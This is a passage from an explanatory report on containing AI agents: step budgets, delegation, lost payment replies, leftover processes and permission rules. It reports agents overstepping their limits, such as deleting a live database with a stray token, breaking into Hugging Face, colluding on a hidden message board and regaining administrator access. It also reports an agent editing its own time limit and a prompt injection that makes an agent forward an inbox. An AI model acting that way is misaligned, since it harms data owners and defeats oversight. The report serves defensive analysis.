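The proof starts with the agents that have no subagents and works upward. Each of these stays within its budget because its counter stops it. Any other agent's total is its own use plus its subagents' totals. If each subagent's total is within its budget, the agent's total is at most its own use plus its subagents' budgets. By the rule, that is at most its own budget. The same argument applies at each higher level, up to the first agent. Retries don't break the proof, because they draw on the same budget.

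The rule has to count the steps the agent takes itself. If it only required the subagents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's, an agent with 50 steps could take all 50 and also give 50 to its subagents, which could together do the same. With two levels of subagents, the group could take up to 150 steps.

This is easy to miss, as an example in the paper shows. The first agent is limited to 30 steps, 100 tool calls and 500,000 tokens.

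| Agent | Steps | Tool calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 15 | 50 | 100,000 |
| Coder | 5 | 15 | 10,000 |
| Tester | 10 | 35 | 50,000 |
| All three subagents | 30 | 100 | 160,000 |
| First agent's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 |

The subagents' budgets fit within the limits, but they use all the steps and tool calls. The first agent has 340,000 tokens left but no steps in which to use them. Under the full rule, this plan is valid only if the first agent does nothing itself.

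The proof also assumes that every tool call has a fixed, known cost. Without that assumption, an agent can pass a check and then exceed its budget, as the agent that used 56,000 tokens did. For varying costs, Talluri and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee about average use, with a bound on the chance of a large excess. For their example of 50 steps and up to 6,000 tokens a step, the chance of using twice a 100,000-token budget is at most about 1 in 67,000. For a 10,000-token budget like the coder's, the same formula shows only that the chance of using twice that budget is at most about 90%, which is nearly useless.

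Talluri and colleagues evaluated their system on a simplified stand-in for real programming tasks, including just five multi-agent jobs. They argue that the limit on resources "functionally bounds blast radius", because an agent cannot keep working indefinitely. That is true of damage that grows with the amount of work, but a single request like the one that deleted the PocketOS database would fit easily within the coder's 15 tool calls.

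### Three payments under a limit of two

Agents can take too many actions even when their budgets add up correctly, because the software may not know whether an action happened. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows two payments and a coordinating agent gives two workers, A and B, a budget of one payment each.

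| Event | Units that the agents can still spend | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Workers A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 |
| B makes its payment | 1 | 1 |
| A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost | 0 | 1 |
| The software stops waiting, assumes that A has failed and returns its unit | 1 | 1 |
| B receives that unit and pays again | 0 | 2 |
| A's payment goes through late | 0 | 3 |

The budgets never exceeded two units, but three payments went through because a missing reply was treated as a failed payment. Returning unused budget, as in Agent Contracts, creates the same risk if the software assumes that an agent that stopped responding did nothing.

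A lost reply to a model call costs a few cents, but a payment or a message to a customer may be impossible to undo. The agent can also go over its limit by more than one payment. If every reply gets lost and the software returns the unit each time, it never records a unit as spent, so a limit of two never takes effect.

Waiting longer does not solve the problem, because a payment that never happened still looks the same as one whose reply is late. Giving each request a unique identifier lets the payment service ignore a repeat of A's request, but not B's second payment, which is a new request with its own identifier. Refunding the extra payment may work, but the refund can fail or cost money, and the agents will already have broken the limit.

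The problem arises between separate machines or programs. Khan's library, described earlier, prevents agents in one program from spending the same budget twice, but it does not show what happened to a payment on another company's server.

### Keeping uncertain payments charged

Zhu and Wang propose counting a payment as spent until someone can prove otherwise. Before a worker sends a payment, the software sets aside a unit for it and saves a record that survives a crash. The request then goes through a gateway that every payment has to pass. If no reply comes, the unit still counts as spent.

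A signed receipt from the gateway settles the payment. The unit becomes available again only if the gateway proves that the payment did not happen and never will. To do that, the gateway first has to refuse any copy of the request that arrives late, but this is not enough by itself because it may already have accepted the original. If nobody can establish what happened, the software gives up the unit for good.

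In the example, B pays once, A's unit still counts as used, and B has no units left. When A's payment goes through late, the total is two payments. But under this rule, the agents sometimes do less than the user allowed. If A's request had never reached the gateway, only one payment would have happened, and A's unit would have stayed unavailable until the gateway confirmed that the request never arrived. An agent allowed 20 changes to a live system can make only 17 others if it loses track of three.

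Workers that lose contact with each other can exceed a shared limit. If one unit remains and two workers each see it as available, both can use it. Zhu and Wang prove that disconnected workers can safely continue only if each received its own units in advance. A worker that runs out then has to wait, even if the other has units left.

If two agents pass budgets to the same subagent, the subagent may add them together only if they contain different units. Otherwise, ten units that reach it by two routes are counted as twenty.

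Zhu and Wang tested their method with two programs that check small versions of it and with an experiment that deliberately crashed cooperating processes. The method stayed within its limit in every case they tried, and the tests caught a faulty version that returned units after a timeout. They did not test it with commercial models or in a working business, and their guarantee covers only the failures they describe.

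The guarantee also assumes that an agent can pay only through the gateway. At PocketOS, the agent found a token in an unrelated file and sent its request directly to the hosting company. A gateway would have recorded nothing if the agent could bypass it this way. The budget covers only agents that receive their units from it, so it does not restrict agents that have separate budgets but cooperate by exchanging messages.

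To limit the total dollars paid, the gateway must also enforce a maximum for each payment, because a limit of two payments would still allow two of $90,000. Zhu and Wang state that their guarantee is unavailable if the gateway cannot do this.

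## What continues after an agent is stopped?

When a run reaches its limit, the program around the model stops calling the model. This does not undo the agent's earlier actions. A server that the agent started keeps running, a message it sent stays in the recipient's inbox, and a file it wrote is still there when the next run begins.

### What a run leaves behind

| What remains | Why halting the agent does not end it | What ends it |
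|---|---|---|
| Running processes | The operating system runs them, not the agent's loop | Stopping the process itself |
| Scheduled jobs | A scheduler starts them at set times | Removing the schedule |
| Deployed code | Every user's request runs it again | Restoring the old version |
| Accounts and credentials | Services accept them from anyone who holds them | Deleting or revoking them |
| Published material | Other people may have copies | Often nothing |
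| Notes and memory files | The next run reads them | Deleting or correcting them |

Even an order to stop a process can fail. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that the identifier of a background task can belong to a wrapper, a small program that launched the actual process. The agent's software can then report that the task has stopped while the process is still running. The experiments did not measure how often such controls fail in everyday use.

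An agent may also leave something running because it considers the job done. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent, Ash, that handled a request about a file by starting two background scripts, a monitor and an updater, and then declared the setup complete. Both scripts looped endlessly. When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed the problems, including that the loops would be hard to stop later, but left both running. A loop that acts every ten seconds acts 8,640 times a day, but the agent's step counter records only the launch.

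Agents in the same study also set up scheduled jobs with no end date. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes personal assistants like OpenClaw, which are designed to start background runs on a schedule, without a message from the user. These runs read the same memory files as the runs the user starts. If each scheduled run can take 20 steps and one starts every half hour, the agent can take 960 steps a day.

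Deployed code, credentials and published material can keep having effects after an agent is stopped. The online shop that undercharged customers by $5 an order would have kept losing money with the agent switched off. OpenAI's long-running model posted its speedrun result on GitHub, and closing the submission didn't undo the disclosure to contestants who had already seen it.

### Ten short runs and one long one

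An agent that keeps notes between runs can get past a limit that applies only to each run. Suppose an agent has a list of 200 refund requests of up to $100 each, handles one per step, and may take 20 steps per run, so the bound *N* × *h* is $2,000 per run. In each run, the agent reads its notes in the first step, issues 18 refunds, and uses the last step to record which requests it has handled. A person or a scheduled job then starts the next run. After ten runs, the agent has issued 180 refunds worth up to $18,000, and it finishes the list in the twelfth.

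The software can save the step of reading the notes by putting them into the opening prompt. The model can save the step of updating them by requesting the edit in the same response as a refund. Ten runs of 20 steps then issue all 200 refunds, as one run of 200 steps would, and the counter never goes above 20.

If each run uses *c* of its *N* steps for notes, *R* runs do *R* × (*N* − *c*) steps of work. The notes also make a four-action limit less effective against the five-action database attack, because a second run can continue where the first stopped.

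Short runs can even use fewer tokens in total. With the token figures used for `auth.ts`, one run of 200 steps reads about 10.3 million input tokens, because every prompt repeats the whole conversation. Ten runs of 20 steps read about 1.3 million, or 1.5 million if the notes add 1,000 tokens to each prompt. A token limit on the whole task would therefore restrict one long run much more than ten short ones.

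Real handovers lose more than two steps. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted agents at set points in 75 software tasks and had a second agent continue from the same files, with or without notes. They measured effort in events, meaning actions by the model and results from its tools.

| Second agent's model | Median events, files only | Median events, files and summary notes | Solved, files only | Solved, files and summary notes |
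|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 | 53 | 46.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemma | 49 | 33 | 42.5% | 44.2% |
| Devstral | 175 | 123 | 34.3% | 43.6% |

Notes saved a lot of effort but improved the results less, and the gain in solved tasks was statistically significant only for Devstral. The solved rates also overstate how well the handovers worked, because the first agent had already solved the task at 61 of the 181 points where KC and Budathoki interrupted the work. At the 110 points where the work was unfinished and nothing was broken, second agents completed 13.6–23.6% of the tasks when they had only the files and 23.6–28.2% with the best kind of handover.

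The experiment suggests that ten linked runs often achieve less than their combined number of actions would allow when the work is hard to explain to the next run. However, its models were fairly small, and each task changed hands only once, whereas ten runs would require nine handovers. The refund list is easy to hand over because the next run only needs to know which requests are done. Repetitive harm probably continues across runs more easily than a difficult repair does.

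### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the events for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

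In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a program through one particular weakness. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed-off environment and with its own allowance, which let some run for several days. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from one shared service, which stored whatever they wrote to it. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task used the service to ask other agents for ideas. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

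Most of the attacking agents were trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

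The message board allowed work to continue after the agent that began it had stopped. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining allowance introduced itself. The agent that had started the board sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent then directed hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to the new agent. Some agents also left behind small programs that sent information to the board after the agents had finished.

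Per-agent limits did not cover this. Budget conservation would not have helped either, because the agents had not started one another, so no parent's budget covered the group.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs, not a budget, but they don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because these agents had stopped and partly because the attack had not produced what the agents were looking for. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The messages stayed on the board, and a later group of agents found it and copied its method of signing messages.

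After agents caused an outage of the shared service on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a fresh copy without the old messages. Two days after the switch, agents had built a new message board. OpenAI attributes this partly to training, where agents had used improvised message boards since May and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Deleting the messages could not remove a tendency that training had strengthened.

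On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier runs had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's account is the only source for this, because the outside investigation covered events only through 13 July.

The outside investigators faced other limits on their access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, could ask for data but not search the company's systems, and could not query the main model. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate contain a little over 90% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July. Because there was so much material, they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in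 the attack. They caught several errors in this analysis and cannot rule out more errors or deliberate deception.

### Behaviour near the end of an allowance

An agent about to run out of steps has little to lose by failing, so a limit could make its last steps riskier. Some events on the message board fit this idea. To learn how the scorer worked, agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task, for instance by crashing the program they were supposed to attack. The newcomer that directed much of the work assigned some agents to find others with few steps left and persuade them to take part. An early burst of these experiments also came from agents that were nearly out of steps.

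This doesn't show that a low allowance made agents take more risks. The recruiters looked for agents with little allowance left, and some of their recruits already believed that the scorer would fail them. An agent with a very large allowance also agreed to end its run for an experiment, while another that was close to submitting its answer removed its own experiment because it judged the risk to its task too high. Wijk and colleagues don't compare how often agents with small and large remaining allowances took such risks. The volunteers mainly risked their own results, not harm to outsiders.

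OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. With smaller allowances, fewer models would probably have joined, even if some of them took more risks at the end.

Outside this incident, agents often adjust little to their limits. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that a standard agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.77 searches when it was allowed 30 and 14.24 when it was allowed 100. Both averages are well below the limits, so they are weak evidence of how an agent behaves as it nears one.

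In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to estimate at each step how much more budget they would need, and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. An agent that misjudges how much it still needs can't plan a safe place to stop. Some agents also don't accept their limits. Sakana AI reported in 2024 that its research agent had tried to extend its time limit by editing its code.

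According to UK AISI, Inspect lets a program look up how much of a sample's limit remains. Developers could have the program pass that number to the agent, or reserve the last few steps for finishing or undoing what the agent has begun.

### Harm from stopping midway

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 10,000 customer records from an old table to a new one. In step 1 it inspects the old table. In each of steps 2 to 21 it copies 500 records and deletes them from the old table. In step 22 it switches the shop's software to the new table. Until then, customers whose records have moved can't log in.

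| Step limit | Records moved | Customers locked out when the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 21 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 22 | 10,000 | 0 |

The most harmful limit is one step below the number the job needs. If the job needs 22 steps, a limit of 21 stops the agent while people are still locked out. Raising the limit to 22 lets the agent finish and leaves nobody locked out, so a lower limit does not always mean less harm.

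The agent can avoid this problem by copying all the records first, then switching the software, and deleting the old records last. The shop then keeps working wherever the run stops, as long as nobody changes a record between its copy and the switch. Many databases also offer transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. But a database transaction can't undo an email or a payment. Li and colleagues compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found that agents lacked 65 of them, including transactions.

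Interrupting an agent can leave working software broken. At 10 of the 181 points (about 5.5%) where KC and Budathoki interrupted an agent, the code failed tests that had passed before the agent edited it. They chose points just after an edit or a test result, but a step limit can stop an agent at any point, so the rate under a step limit may differ.

A different problem occurs when an agent is stopped after sending payments but before recording them. In the refund example, suppose one request fails and the agent tries it again. The agent uses one step to read its notes, one on the failed request and 18 on refunds, so it reaches the 20-step limit before it can update the notes. The next run starts from the same notes and pays the same 18 customers again, which could cost up to $1,800. The late payments in the earlier example had a similar result, but the cause there was a lost reply.

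A safer agent records each refund before sending it and marks it as confirmed afterwards. The next run can check with the payment service about any unconfirmed refund. Keeping these records takes more tool calls, so a tight limit encourages the agent to skip them.

The person in charge can also undo a limit by letting the agent continue. Suppose a 25-step limit interrupts 200 runs a month and one of them is going wrong. Someone who has pressed "continue" 199 times for good reason will probably press it that time too. If each press starts a new count, three presses turn 25 steps into 100. But always refusing isn't a good rule, because a run stopped in the middle of a migration needs someone to finish or reverse it.

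### Disposable environments, expiry and clean-up

An operator can run the agent in a disposable environment and destroy it after each run. This removes the files, processes and scheduled jobs inside it, including the notes file that links the ten runs. It also prevents useful work from continuing, unless a person carries the notes over. OpenAI's agents already had a separate environment for each run, but they left their messages in the shared service, which outlived those environments.

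Credentials that expire limit some of what can continue after an agent is stopped. A password that works for only 30 minutes becomes useless to a leftover process, or to a later run that finds it in the notes. Hugging Face achieved something similar by revoking credentials on 13 July. Expiry doesn't prevent damage within the 30 minutes, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. It also fails if the agent has already used the credential to create new ones. On 19 July, agents could generate new administrator credentials. A credential that expires during a migration interrupts it, just as a step limit would.

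Operators can also give background jobs an expiry time. With a one-hour lifetime, a loop that acts every ten seconds would act at most 360 times. Software outside the agent has to set the deadline, since Ash's scripts had no end condition.

Anything an agent leaves behind without an expiry date has to be cleaned up, which requires a list of what to remove. In the first hours of 20 July, people at OpenAI ended six groups of running programs that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. They had to find these after the fact. Software that handles the agent's tool calls could record each new account, job and process as the agent creates it, though it would miss anything a script creates on its own.

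Clean-up can also do damage, as in the cases of Guillemot's home directory and Grigorev's infrastructure list. It is safer to delete only recorded items, after checking that each one belongs to the run, and then to check that the processes have ended.

None of this limits how much an agent does over many runs. That requires counting steps across all runs of a task, so that pressing "continue" uses up the remaining steps instead of starting a new count. With a limit of 60 steps on the refund task, the agent has to stop after three runs, when it has issued 54 refunds worth at most $5,400.

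It is difficult to recognise when separate runs belong to the same task. With LiteLLM's proxy, for example, runs more than an hour apart would each start from zero by default. In the July incident, a limit on each task would have covered both the agent that started the board and its successor, which had the same assignment. It would not have capped the 700 agents together, because they were working on many different tasks. Capping their combined requests would have required a counter on the shared service or on the connection to the internet.

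## How do limits on the type of action compare?

A type limit restricts which kinds of action an agent may take, however often it takes them. An operator can withhold a tool, issue a password with fewer permissions, block network access, allow reading but not writing, or require a person's approval before certain actions. Most of these rules lower *h*, the most harm one action can do, while a step limit lowers *N*, the number of actions allowed.

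With a 50-step limit, refunds of up to $100 and the database password, the refund agent can lose at most $2,004,900 in one run, $2 million of it through a single command. If the operator takes away the password and sets no step limit, the agent's total losses have no ceiling because it can issue refunds for as long as it runs. But at one refund every 12 seconds, it loses at most $30,000 an hour. It would need about 67 hours to lose $2 million, and someone would probably notice before then.

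### How operators enforce type limits

The simplest limit on the type of action is a list of the tools an agent may use. If the program running the agent doesn't offer a tool, the model can't use it, whatever its instructions are. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises operators to rely on such controls instead of telling the agent in its prompt not to use a tool. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need web search because it already has up-to-date software documentation.

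A scoped credential is a password or token that works only for certain actions or data. The service that receives the request enforces the limit, so it holds even if the agent gets around its own software. IMDA recommends credentials that expire, that the agent can't pass on, and that never give it more power than the person it works for has. That last condition would have changed nothing at PocketOS, because the founder could delete the database himself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there.

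Network restrictions use a firewall or proxy at the edge of the agent's environment to let through only requests to approved addresses. Each approved address is a possible way out, as the shared software service was for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

With read-only access, the database or file system rejects every change. The agent can't do harm by deleting data, but if it can read customer records, it can still leak them.

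Human approval works differently from the other four. The software pauses before a listed action until a person decides whether to allow it. Approval lowers the chance of harm but doesn't change *h*, because an approved deletion destroys as much as an unapproved one.

### Rules on every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents software that checks each tool call against a list of rules before it runs. A rule names a tool and can set conditions on the values the agent passes to it. If no rule allows a call, the software blocks it. The check doesn't use a language model, so no one can get an exception through persuasion.

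In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list says to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a prompt injection, text planted by an attacker to look like an instruction, which tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. Without protection, the agent sends the inbox in step 4 and posts the summary in step 5, so the user sees the task completed. A limit of four steps would have let the theft through and blocked the summary.

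With Progent, a language model writes the rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. At first, the rules allow only a search for Alice's email. After the agent has read the list, the model proposes adding the tools for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. Once the agent has the name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. No rule allows sending email, so step 4 fails and the agent goes on to post the summary.

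An attacker could also try to fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed set of rules with the current one. If the new set allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise the change needs approval, as 6% of updates did.

Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted attacks, and on ASB, a similar test with ten scenarios.

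| Test | Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | Initial rules, never updated | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updated rules, every change approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Updated rules, a person reviews the rules and each expansion | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updated rules, every change approved automatically | 3.9% |
| ASB | Rules written by hand | 0% |

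The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. A cruder defence picked the tools for each task but did not check the values passed to them. It blocked fewer attacks and prevented more useful work.

The 1.0% and 3.9% come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The reduction therefore came from a model writing sensible rules, not from the solver's guarantee. Newer models also leave fewer successful attacks to prevent. With no protection, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent lowered that to 0.5%.

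A remaining 1% attack success rate can still matter to someone who faces many attacks. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. In practice, successful attacks probably cluster. On ASB, most of them used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

Progent can't help when the harm lies within the allowed calls, for instance when an attacker's web page persuades a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand, and that hostile text could lead the update mechanism to loosen them. The solver detects such loosening, but someone still has to reject it. The tests cover only planted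 attacks, so they don't show how often such rules would stop an agent's own mistakes.

### When one tool can do almost anything

A rule about `send_email` is useful because that tool does one thing, but a shell runs whatever command it receives. If an operator forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, an agent can delete the same files with a two-line Python script, and a rule that allows Python allows nearly any action.

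Many users do that. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow a whole interpreter such as Python. An agent that operates a computer through its screen raises the same problem because it can click on anything a person could, and Progent can't yet check clicks.

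One response is to limit the environment the tool runs in. The operator can run the shell in a sandbox that holds only the project's files, has no passwords for live systems and can reach only a few network addresses. The agent may then run any command, and *h* depends on what the sandbox contains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two drawbacks: every new capability needs configuring, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

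Sandboxes and tool software can also have holes, like the one OpenAI's long-running model found. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 frameworks that could let an attacker run code. A step counter is much simpler to build correctly, as Khan's four-line version showed.

Another approach is to have a second model judge commands by their effects, as Anthropic's auto mode does in Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier that decides whether to block them. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocks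 in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision back to the user.

When the classifier takes over, Anthropic suspends the user's rules that allow whole interpreters, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip its check. The company concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. A classifier can handle commands that no list anticipated,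 but it lacks the certainty of a fixed rule.

### The same command in a different place

At PocketOS, a rule allowing or forbidding volume deletion would have applied to test and live volumes alike. A more exact rule would list the volumes the agent may delete, but somebody would have to keep that list correct.

Agents doing ordinary work sometimes wrongly assume that a resource is for testing when other people share it, or that a branch of the code is their own. Anthropic lists this as one of four causes of dangerous actions. In one internal case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

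Separate credentials for each environment remove most of the guesswork. If the agent's token works only in the test environment, a request to delete the live database fails even if the agent confuses the two environments. But the limit has to cover every credential the agent can reach, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Anthropic's default settings block even the search for other usable credentials. In another internal case, an agent had to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked it.

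The checking software can also look up relevant facts before it decides. For example, the classifier receives the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved changes, and information on whether the destination is public or private before an upload of code. This only works for facts the software can query, so it wouldn't have helped in the alleged case of the 614 links unless the check had followed the links itself.

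### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

An agent that may read private emails and send messages can leak the emails without exceeding either permission. OpenAI has similarly observed that acceptable steps in a long run can lead to an unacceptable outcome. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of tools. Reviewing 20 tools one at a time takes 20 decisions, but those tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

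Meta's answer is to limit a few broad properties instead of every combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of these three within one session:

- it processes input that an attacker could have written
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

The case for limiting the type of action rests on the premise that nobody can yet reliably detect prompt injection. An operator must therefore assume that some hostile text will take control of the agent, and make sure the agent can do little harm when that happens. To steal data this way, an attacker needs to get text into the agent, use the agent to reach private data, and get that data out. Blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft, however cleverly the text is written.

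Meta works this through for an assistant that manages a user's inbox.

| What the operator removes | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data | The agent works in a test environment with no real data | Help with the real inbox |
| Outside communication | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Speed, or replies to new contacts |

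If the job needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not run unsupervised and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check. The agent may also switch which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

A step limit is a poor substitute here. The theft takes about three steps: opening the hostile email, reading the inbox and sending the message. An email assistant needs at least that many steps to do its job.

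Meta says its Rule of Two doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS agent could access and change a sensitive system, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that it had read hostile text, so it would have satisfied the rule when it deleted the database. The rule can also fail between sessions. A new session starts with an empty conversation, but if the agent keeps notes, they can carry hostile text over from an earlier session.

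More exact methods track data as the agent uses it. Shi and colleagues describe two of these, FIDES and CaMeL. FIDES labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and follows the labels through everything the agent does, but someone must label the sources in advance. CaMeL uses only the user's request to determine how data may flow, but it requires changes to the agent's design and makes the agent less useful.

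Some jobs can be designed to avoid the combination. IMDA's framework includes an account from Terminal 3, a company whose agent runs a monthly payroll. A protected hardware module stores the salaries and bank details and does the calculations. The agent handles only reference codes, so an attacker who hijacked it would not get the salary data.

Limits on the type of action don't stop an agent from getting a person to do the forbidden part. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of an agent that sends a permitted email persuading the recipient to take an action the agent may not take itself. As a defence, it proposed letting agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels.

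### Approvals that nobody reads

Many type limits require a person's approval in the hard cases, so their effectiveness depends on how well that person reviews the requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone is little evidence of careless review, since most of the requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

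Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 testers, hired through a research firm, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6%. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

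The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than real users. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic has an interest in promoting auto mode, its own product, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is still large, because the classifier caught 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers caught 6 that the classifier had allowed.

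Suppose an agent asks to run the $2 million command in one run out of 10,000. If every request is approved, the expected loss is $200 per run. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of such requests lowers that to about $173, and a tired reviewer who catches 5% lowers it to $190. If the agent's credential can't delete the database, the expected loss from this command is zero.

Asking reviewers about fewer calls, for instance only the 0.8% or so that look irreversible, should help because attention falls during a session. It would not be enough if reviewers behaved like the testers, who missed five out of six dangerous commands even when fresh.

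To make requests easier to judge, IMDA suggests keeping them short, stating the risk, and asking the reviewer for a written justification when the stakes are high. In the same framework, the Chinese technology company Tencent says its coding agent explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language, which might alert a user to the `~/` at the end of a deletion command. Neither IMDA nor Tencent gives figures on how much these measures improve people's decisions.

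Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety software had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. Another limitation is that a model did the grading. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

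### Unforeseen actions and lost work

A list of forbidden actions permits any action its writer didn't think of, while a list of allowed actions also blocks useful actions that its writer missed. Progent uses a list of allowed actions. In its example, the initial rules allowed only a search for one email, and the agent could not have summarised anything if nobody had widened them.

The choice depends on which error does more harm. Wrongly blocking a call usually leads to a retry or a question to the user, whereas failing to block a deletion may destroy a database. Progent and Anthropic's classifier both explain each refusal, so the agent can look for another way. The other way may also be harmful. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one of Anthropic's agents tried to publish the same report on a public site, but the classifier blocked it.

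In an example from IMDA's framework, Dayos, which sells automation software, divided the work of its IT support desk by scoring each kind of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Requests | Share | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests, status questions | 60% | Handle them alone, with an audit every two weeks |
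| Corrections to account lists and data links, failed connections | 30% | Diagnose, then act once an engineer approves |
| Changes to live software, security or permissions | 10% | Nothing |

Out of 1,000 requests, engineers would approve 300 fixes and do 100 jobs entirely themselves. The company supplied these figures itself and doesn't report how often the agent made errors in each group.

Step limits and type limits hinder different kinds of tasks. A low step limit cuts off long tasks, as it did for Gemini 3.8 Flash on CLASHarness. A type limit doesn't affect a long task that uses only permitted actions, but it prevents a two-step task that needs one forbidden action.

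### Both kinds of limit on the same cases

| Case | Step limit | Type limit |
|---|---|---|
| One large action | No help unless the run ends first | Prevents it, if the rule covers both the action and its target |
| Runaway loop | Stops it | No help if the repeated action is allowed |
| Many small harms | Caps the total at *N* × *h* | Removes forbidden kinds, with no cap on the rest |
| Delegation | Multiplies unless all agents share a counter | Holds for any number of subagents with the same rules |
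| Persistent state | Leaves jobs, accounts and files in place | Can forbid creating them |
| Harmful combinations | Rules out only those longer than the limit | Needs rules about combinations |
| Cost to useful work | Falls on long tasks | Falls on tasks that need a forbidden action, and on reviewers |
| Ease of checking | One number, which shows little about harm | Many rules, which may have gaps |

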